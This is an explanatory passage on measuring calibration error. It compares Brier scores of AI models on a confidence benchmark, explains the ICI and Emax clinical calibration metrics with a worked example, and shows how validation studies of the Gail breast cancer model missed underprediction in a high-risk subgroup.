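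*ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score instead of ECE, so a constant forecast gains no advantage. Of its 15 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7% of questions right, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, at 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. The Brier score also depends on how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so Claude's lead doesn't prove that it had the smallest calibration error.

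### Average and maximum error in clinical prediction

Researchers who test medical risk models face the same problem, and they often publish an average error, a maximum error and the calibration curve together. Austin and Steyerberg (2019), in *The Integrated Calibration Index (ICI) and related metrics for quantifying the calibration of logistic regression models*, describe measures based on a smooth curve instead of bins. If pᵢ is a patient's predicted risk and ĉ(pᵢ) is the height of the fitted curve at that risk, then

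ICI = (1/n) Σᵢ |ĉ(pᵢ) − pᵢ|

Emax = maxᵢ |ĉ(pᵢ) − pᵢ|

The integrated calibration index (ICI) corresponds to ECE, and Emax corresponds to the maximum calibration error. E50 and E90 are the median and the 90th percentile of the distances that the ICI averages.

Suppose 950 of 1,000 patients have a predicted risk of 5% and a fitted risk of 6%, while the other 50 have a predicted risk of 40% and a fitted risk of 60%. The ICI is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0195, which looks small. E90 is only 0.01, because the patients with the larger error make up less than a tenth of the total. Emax is 0.20, which is the error for those 50 patients.

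The smooth curve shares the weaknesses of binning. It depends on the amount of smoothing, much as a binned estimate depends on bin width, and Emax often comes from the end of the curve, where there may be few patients. A confidence band around the curve helps a reader judge whether a large Emax is noise.

*Calibration: the Achilles heel of predictive analytics* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. If the event affects 2% of patients, that means about 10,000 patients.

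### A breast cancer model that failed in a high-risk group

The Gail model estimates a woman's risk of developing invasive breast cancer from factors including her age, family history and earlier biopsy results. Rockhill, Spiegelman and colleagues (2001), in *Validation of the Gail et al. Model of Breast Cancer Risk Prediction and Implications for Chemoprevention*, tested it on 82,109 American nurses. Over five years, 1,354 of the women developed breast cancer. The model had predicted 94% of that number, so its average predicted risk was only about 0.1 percentage points too low.

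The model also did well at higher predicted risks. Among women with a predicted five-year risk of at least 1.67%, it predicted 1.04 times as many cancers as were observed.

*Assessment of the Accuracy of the Gail Model in Women With Atypical Hyperplasia* (Pankratz, Hartmann and colleagues, 2008) tested the Gail model on 331 women whose biopsies had shown abnormal but non-cancerous cells, a condition that greatly increases the risk of breast cancer and that the model takes into account. Over an average of nearly 14 years, the model predicted about 35 cancers, but 58 occurred. The ratio of observed to predicted cases was 1.66, with a 95% interval from 1.29 to 2.15, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The model was also no better than random guessing at identifying which of these women would develop cancer.

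The two studies followed different women for different lengths of time, so the longer follow-up may explain part of the difference in results. But the error affected women for whom an accurate risk estimate matters a great deal, since doctors may offer them preventive drugs. Their average predicted risk was about 10.5%, but 17.5% developed cancer. If such women made up 1% of a population, this gap of 7 percentage points would add at most 0.0007 to the ECE.

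Emax might not reveal the error either, because women with abnormal biopsies may have the same predicted risks as many other women whose predictions are accurate. Pankratz and colleagues found the error because they examined women with abnormal biopsies separately.
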